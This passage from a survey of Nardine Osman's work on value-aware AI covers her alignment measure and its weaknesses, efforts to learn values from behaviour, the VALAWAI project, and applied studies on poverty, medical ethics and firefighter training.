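To measure how well an entity *e* (a person, program or community) is aligned with a taxonomy, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the degree to which *e* satisfies each property by that property's importance, and divide the sum by the number of properties:

$$A(e, V_c) = \frac{\sum_{p} I_c(p)\cdot sd(e,p)}{\text{number of properties}}$$

The degree of satisfaction has to come from a model of how *e* behaves. For a system of communicating agents, they suggest testing properties at the states the system can reach, the technique from Osman's thesis.

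In their example, a community satisfies *p*₁ to degree 0.5 and *p*₃ to degree 0.9, with importances of 1 and 0.5. Its alignment with fairness is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475. They call this a weighted average, but an ordinary weighted average would divide by the total importance. A community that satisfied both properties completely would score only 0.75. If the unused *p*₂ counts as a third property with importance 0, the example's score falls to 0.317. Dividing by the total importance would give 0.633 whether or not *p*₂ is counted, and would make it easier to compare communities with different priorities.

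One objection is that checkable properties favour consequentialist ethics, in which only outcomes matter. Someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself will not be satisfied with a measure of a lie's consequences. Osman and d'Inverno reply that a property can also apply to an action, such as "lying is never acceptable", if the language for writing properties is expressive enough.

This answers the objection as far as representation goes, but averaging the scores raises it again. Suppose an agent lies, scoring −1 on that property, and fully satisfies two others of equal importance. Its alignment is (−1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.33, so good results can outweigh a broken prohibition. The general form of the measure doesn't specify how to combine the scores, and a designer could give some properties a veto. Osman's work on norms is more openly consequentialist. Montes and colleagues hold that a norm is moral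 only to the extent that its effects agree with people's values.

### What makes an AI system value-aware

In 2025 Osman defined value-aware AI in the form of a dictionary entry. By her definition, a value-aware system identifies and understands a person's value system, abides by it, and uses it to explain its own behaviour and that of others. Montes and colleagues had used the term more narrowly in 2023, for an agent with an explicit representation of what its values mean in practice.

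Value alignment corresponds to the middle part of the definition. A system can behave in line with someone's values without representing them, because its engineers chose good rules. But such a system could not tell the person which value a decision served, or notice that a new user means something different by fairness. Osman also wants value-aware systems to show people which values their own actions promote, so that they can make better-informed decisions.

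**Identifying and understanding values.** This includes the taxonomy and methods for learning what values mean to the people concerned. Osman thinks a designer cannot just look up the right definition. Income inequality, for example, can be measured by the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many others, and which one fits depends on the context. She therefore wants systems to learn from people's feedback or behaviour.

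**Abiding by values** applies to the decisions of individual agents and to the norms of a whole system. Montes and colleagues argue that the agents themselves should choose the norms. A human designer gives each agent its values and their meanings, along with ways to predict a norm's effects and reach agreement with other agents. Since agents may start with conflicting meanings for the same value, the norms they agree on may go against some agents' values.

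It therefore helps an agent to know how the others judge a norm. Montes, Osman and Sierra addressed this in a 2023 workshop paper on the perspective-dependent alignment of norms. As Osman summarises it, their agents use theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want, to judge a norm by other agents' value systems as well as their own.

Suppose a player in the 2021 tax example cares about equality and wants to propose the incremental tax. If she believes her opponent cares only about his own gain, she can score the tax using his preferences, see that he is likely to refuse it and look for another proposal. Her prediction may be wrong if she has misjudged his preferences. Osman says the method could eventually help agents negotiate over norms. In related work, she and her colleagues add social values such as fairness to automated negotiation, so that agents consider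 more than their own benefit.

The longer paper with d'Inverno also suggests that agents could persuade each other to change their value systems, because this might allow agreements that were previously impossible. This is in tension with the aim of abiding by a person's values, since a system that can change those values could improve its alignment score without improving its behaviour.

Osman calls research on explaining behaviour "underdeveloped". She intends to build on the taxonomy, whose properties could supply the content of an explanation. For instance, uHelp could show a community that it scored poorly on fairness because two volunteers did most of the work, an explanation that a label alone would not support.

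### Writing taxonomies by hand or learning them

The greatest practical challenge for the model, according to Osman and d'Inverno, is specifying the nodes, arrows, importances and properties for every value in every context. People can discuss what fairness means to them, but engineers have to write the properties, and not everyone has the time or ability to specify the rest. Alternatively, AI could learn the taxonomy and people could approve or correct it, although the AI will make mistakes.

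Tzeng and Dignum (2025) cite the model in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, where they argue that abstract values need concrete definitions before anyone can link them to behaviour. They add that such values are hard to measure objectively and that their definitions may become outdated. In their example, two people appeal to the same value, but one defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs to the community and the other opposes it because pollution harms the community. A taxonomy could include both properties, providing jobs and avoiding pollution, under that value. This would show where the two people disagree, but they would still have to settle how much each property counts.

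Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid have tried to learn values from behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts Osman and d'Inverno's general definition of values, but represents them as a flat list instead of a taxonomy. The program first learns what each value means from expert comparisons, such as which of two routes is more sustainable. It then infers from an agent's choices how much weight the agent gives to each value.

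They tested it on simulated firefighters and on drivers in a model of Shanghai's road network. The learned meanings reproduced the correct preference between two courses of action in over 98% of firefighter cases and in all the driving cases. The inferred weights were less reliable. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the program inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It still predicted the driver's routes perfectly, because fast roads also tend to save fuel. By Osman's definition, such a system could abide by the driver's values but explain them wrongly.

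The method also assumes that everyone gives each value the same meaning. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the two meanings of fairness in uHelp as a case where this assumption fails. The method therefore automates the weighting but does not address differences in meaning, which the taxonomy was designed to handle.

In an earlier study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues analysed real choices by 388 Swiss train travellers, who had each chosen between two routes nine times. A single value system matched about 81% of the choices, and three matched 84.5%. About 262 travellers fell into a group that put comfort first, 88 into one that favoured speed and 38 into one that favoured low cost. This supports Osman and d'Inverno's view that a group's values may not match those of its members. However, the researchers decided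 what the values meant, for example that a cheaper ticket is more cost-efficient. Comfort was partly undefined, and they suspect that their single-system model therefore attributed some choices to comfort that had other causes.

Language models can find values on a much larger scale. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude models to analyse 308,210 conversations with Claude from February 2025. They identified 3,307 values in the AI's responses and sorted them into a four-level taxonomy, mostly automatically. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. The results also support the idea that values depend on context, since autonomy appeared as "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "learner autonomy" in education. But these values are all short labels, and someone would still have to write the properties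 that define "patient autonomy" before a machine could measure alignment with it by Osman and d'Inverno's method.

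## Project leadership and applied studies (2022–2026)

Osman is a tenured scientist (*científico titular*) at IIIA-CSIC, the post that Osman (2024) gives on her website. A paper on firefighter training from December 2025, described below, is the newest dated evidence that she still works at the institute, although it doesn't give her rank. Osman lists three projects from these years in which she had a leading role:

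| Project | Dates | Sum | Funder | Her role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHYMAS | September 2021 – August 2024 | €76,351 | Spanish science ministry | Co-principal investigator |
| VALAWAI | October 2022 – September 2026 | €3.9 million | European Commission | Lead scientist |
| VAE | December 2022 – November 2024 | €1.9 million | Spanish science ministry, with Next Generation EU money | Coordinator |

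Value Awareness Engineering (VAE) is the project Osman ran as a whole. She doesn't name its partners. It is also hard to tell which results came from VAE, because her group acknowledges all three projects in its papers on poverty and medicine. RHYMAS was about real-time simulations for emergency training.

### VALAWAI

Carles Sierra, IIIA's director when the grant was announced, heads VALAWAI (Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence), which CSIC coordinates. According to the project's *Acknowledgements*, Sony Europe leads on social media, the Italian Institute of Technology and Ghent University work on social robots, CSIC and the Hospital del Mar Research Institute in Barcelona work on medical protocols, and Studio Stelluti handles publicity. The Hospital del Mar Research Institute and its hospital manage nearly €950,000 of the grant, according to the institute's *European Support for Validating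 Artificial Intelligence Tools Sensitive to Human Values* (2022).

The project aims to produce a toolbox for building value-aware AI. According to *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, on the European Commission's research project database, CORDIS, the toolbox is based on a psychology-informed framework for moral decisions and an architecture that draws on global neuronal workspace theory. In this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The architecture goes well beyond Osman's own definition of value-aware AI, which requires nothing like consciousness.

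CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, the latest detailed account of progress, covers the project up to March 2025, two and a half years into its four-year term. By then the partners had defined the architecture and a set of measures for it, but had only begun collecting data for the three applications. The social media team had found that it could distinguish viewpoints on immigration more finely by using the moral values people express. The robotics team had connected a camera to a conversational robot and written up six interactions with it.

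CORDIS lists two versions of the toolbox among the project's deliverables. It also lists a library for calculating value alignment, which CSIC registered in December 2024. The European Innovation Council's undated page *VALAWAI* describes the project as nearing its final phase, with the partners consolidating the toolbox and testing it in real settings. The planned end date has since passed, but the public record doesn't confirm that the project finished on time or made a final release.

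### Workshops and doctoral students

Osman and Luc Steels, an AI researcher who also works on VALAWAI, started a workshop called Value Engineering in AI and edited the proceedings of its first two editions. The first took place in Kraków on 30 September 2023 and the second in Santiago de Compostela on 19 October 2024, both alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. There was probably a third edition, since the file name of *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, marks it as the final version for 2025. The organisers of that edition are not on record.

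Two of Osman's doctoral students finished in 2024. Nieves Montes wrote her thesis on value engineering for autonomous agents. Thiago Freitas dos Santos wrote his on how a program can keep learning what counts as a norm violation. Osman had three more doctoral students in 2025. Shuxian Pan was using language models to turn written norms into formal ones, Laura Rodriguez was studying negotiation that takes values into account, and Alba Aguilera was simulating human development.

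Freitas dos Santos worked with Osman and Marco Schorlemmer on online communities, where members may disagree about what breaks a rule and may change their minds over time. This is the same problem as the two meanings of fairness in uHelp, but with norms in place of values. Their main paper on it, "Is this a violation?", came out in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. A 2023 paper with Stephen Cranefield and Tony Savarimuthu deals with learning across communities as the meaning of a violation evolves. Another paper, from 2024, is about whether the way a program lays out its explanation influences how people perceive offensive sentences.

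### Poverty in a simulated Barcelona

Aguilera's work continues a project on aporophobia, the philosopher Adela Cortina's word for rejection of the poor. Its researchers study whether laws that discriminate against poor people also hinder efforts to reduce poverty. *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* (Montes, Curto and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation designed to study this, and *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (Aguilera, Montes and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experiments. Osman and Sierra co-wrote both papers.

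The simulation has 100 agents. Their ages, incomes and rents follow city data for four districts of Barcelona (Sarrià-Sant Gervasi, Gràcia, Les Corts and Eixample), and charities supplied data on people without an address. Each agent has needs such as food, shelter and friendship, which become more urgent the longer they go unmet. Work and sleep are fixed, but from 5 pm an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest score:

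$$\sum_{c} \mathrm{Imp}(c) \sum_{n \in c} \mathrm{Sat}(n,a)\cdot \mathrm{Urg}(n)$$

Here Imp(*c*) is the importance of need category *c*, Sat(*n*, *a*) is how far the agent expects action *a* to satisfy need *n*, and Urg(*n*) is the urgency of that need. A homeless agent who badly needs shelter will therefore tend to go to a reception centre.

Aguilera and her co-authors then added six norms from real or proposed policies. Specialist charities helped them decide which ones discriminate against the poor. The last column shows how each norm alone affects the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same wealth) to 1 (a few people have it all).

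| Norm | Discriminatory? | Change in Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unemployed agents receive €700 a month | no | lower |
| 2. Agents with no money receive €735 a month | no | about +3.5% |
| 3. Homeless agents receive a home after a month | no | about +3.5% |
| 4. Agents who sleep on the street or steal food pay a €500 fine | yes | about +3.5% |
| 5. Agents who can't pay the fine go to prison | yes | +18.3% |
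| 6. Agents with no money lose their home after a month | yes | +4.7% |

They tested all 64 combinations of these norms, running ten four-month simulations of each. Norms 1, 2 and 3 together gave the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.405, which was 18.8% below the simulation without norms. The three discriminatory norms together raised the coefficient by 20.8%. A mixed set, norms 2 to 6, gave the highest value, 0.600, though judging by the percentages, the discriminatory norms alone gave about the same. The share of agents that ended up bankrupt was 23.8% without norms, 7.0% with the three non-discriminatory norms and 39.3% with the three discriminatory ones.

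Much of this depends on unemployment benefit, the only norm that reduced inequality by itself. Aguilera and colleagues note that most of the low and middling results include it. The simulation also can't separate discrimination from redistribution, since a €500 fine for sleeping on the street makes poor people poorer regardless of lawmakers' attitudes toward them. In her 2025 overview, Osman writes that aporophobic policies "do in fact lead to larger inequality". This is a fair description of the simulation's results, but they aren't evidence about Barcelona.

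A simulation like this can show what follows from a set of assumptions, including effects that are easy to miss when looking at one policy at a time. For example, a homeless agent who receives a home is reclassified as unemployed and so starts receiving unemployment benefit, which makes norms 1 and 3 work better together. But this effect depends heavily on how the benefit is coded. The real benefit requires past contributions, while the paper's simplified condition checks only whether the agent is unemployed.

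The model would need to resemble the city much more closely to predict the effect of a policy. Its agents know and obey every rule, enforcement never fails, and nobody pays for the benefits as coded. The districts include the city's richest, Sarrià-Sant Gervasi, but not its poorest, Nou Barris. The 2022 design called for measuring poverty by needs such as housing, food and education, but the experiments measured only wealth. Aguilera and colleagues call the model a proof of concept and list a more representative population and more indicators as next steps. The 2022 paper also described plans for versions for Johannesburg and New York.

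*Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) proposes a successor that deals with homelessness. It builds on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which looks at what people are actually able to do and be. A bicycle, for instance, is little use to someone who can't ride or lives somewhere snowy. In the model, such obstacles affect the probability that an action is possible, while needs and values determine which of the possible actions a person prefers. Charities are helping to develop a case study on homelessness and health, but the paper has no simulation results.

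### Four principles at Hospital del Mar

In the poverty model, the researchers chose the measure of inequality themselves, but at Hospital del Mar they wanted to learn what values mean from the people who apply them. The values are the four principles of medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (avoid harm), autonomy and justice. These can conflict, for example when an operation that will help a patient also carries a risk.

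*Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024) presented the plan. The group then spent several months in discussions with three of the hospital's doctors. *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, also by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, describes these discussions as fruitful but slow. The doctors helped identify 13 patient variables that bear on benefit and harm, such as frailty, pain and the ability to wash and eat unaided. They also agreed on three norms for autonomy: inform patients, respect their wishes and don't pressure them. Justice proved too hard, partly because it depends on how the hospital treats other patients.

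Any formula from these discussions would have represented the views of three people, so the group designed a larger study:

1. Five professionals review 75 real cases, 15 each, and pick out those in which an action might serve one principle at the expense of another.
2. The researchers vary these to make 150 synthetic cases.
3. Ten doctors and nurses each take 15 of the cases, with the diagnosis, and predict how the action will change the patient's condition.
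4. Each then judges 45 different cases without the diagnosis, marking every principle as promoted, demoted or not affected. Every case gets three judgements.

A program then searches for the formula that best reproduces the answers for each principle. It builds candidates from the variables, whole numbers and the four operations of arithmetic, and looks for

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \big[\mathrm{Aff}(f) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Comp}(f)\big]$$

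Aff(*f*) is how well the formula fits the answers, Comp(*f*) is the number of operations in it, and λ sets how strongly the search favours simple formulas.

For autonomy, each of the three norms scores 1 if staff respected it and 0 if they didn't. The paper suggests combining the scores in a weighted sum. With equal weights, a treatment that a patient had refused could still score two thirds. The search could also come up with the product of the three scores, which, unlike the average in Osman and d'Inverno's model, falls to 0 if staff break even one norm. The professionals' answers should help to show which version is closer to their thinking.

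The published search mistakenly includes the professional's own answer among its building blocks. A formula that just returns that answer fits perfectly and needs no operations, so it would always score best. Leaving the answer out of the building blocks fixes this. A harder problem is that with 26 inputs (13 variables, each before and after treatment) and only 150 cases, quite different formulas might fit about equally well.

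Neither the paper nor CORDIS's account of VALAWAI up to March 2025 reports any answers from the ten professionals or any learned formulas. The follow-up, *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025), proposes an algorithm called the Bioethical Protocol Recommender. It learns clinicians' definitions of the principles, uses them to compare possible actions for a patient, and builds a protocol from the actions that align best.

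### Training firefighters

Osman used emergency response as a test case in her thesis and returned to it in *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025), which presents a system that scores a trainee's decisions against the fire service's values. Those values differ between services. Many services in Ecuador stress self-sacrifice, while the Catalan Fire Brigade puts its firefighters' safety first.

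The scenario is a fire in a block of flats with four people inside. Each state records the intensity of the fire, the number of occupants, whether the equipment is ready, whether the firefighter knows the situation, and the firefighter's health, which makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 400 states. In each state the trainee can evacuate an occupant, contain the fire, suppress it aggressively, prepare equipment or gather information.

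After consulting members of the Catalan brigade, Osman and colleagues chose two values that often conflict: professionalism (following procedure, including safety rules) and proximity (responding quickly to the community's needs). Every action gets a score from −1 to 1 for each value, depending on the state. Gathering information, for example, scores +1 for professionalism but −0.5 for proximity, because it delays the rescue. The scores apply to the action itself, regardless of its outcome, whereas the 2021 formula for value alignment was based only on the states that followed.

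The table adds up the published scores for four ways of handling the fire. In the last three, the trainee gathers information and prepares the equipment, then puts out the fire and evacuates everyone.

| Approach | Professionalism | Proximity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start evacuating at once | 0 to 2 | 2.0 | Firefighter incapacitated after two attempts |
| Contain the fire in two steps | 7.1 | 3.8 | Everyone out, no injury |
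| Suppress it aggressively in one step | 6.1 | 3.9 | Everyone out, firefighter slightly injured |
| Contain it once, then suppress it | 6.9 | 4.1 | Everyone out, no injury |

The last approach beats the aggressive one on both values, so the system would never recommend the aggressive one. It would not choose between the last approach and containing the fire in two steps, because each is better on one value. An algorithm finds all the Pareto-optimal policies, the courses of action that no other beats in this way, and the trainee can compare them with what they did. The same method can assess a whole protocol. It treats the protocol as a set of permissions, prohibitions and obligations and examines the courses of action they allow, much as MCID did with deontic constraints.

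Rushing in scores badly even on proximity, the value that is supposed to favour speed. The paper describes a fire that changes at random, but none of its rules for the five actions makes the fire grow or an occupant die. Under those rules, gathering information and preparing equipment loses the firefighter 0.6 points of proximity and nothing else. A trainee would therefore never face the hardest version of the dilemma, in which someone may die while the firefighter gets ready.

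Osman and colleagues implemented the system and simulated firefighters' actions with it, but had not tried it in real training when the paper appeared. They hope to test it with the Catalan brigade.
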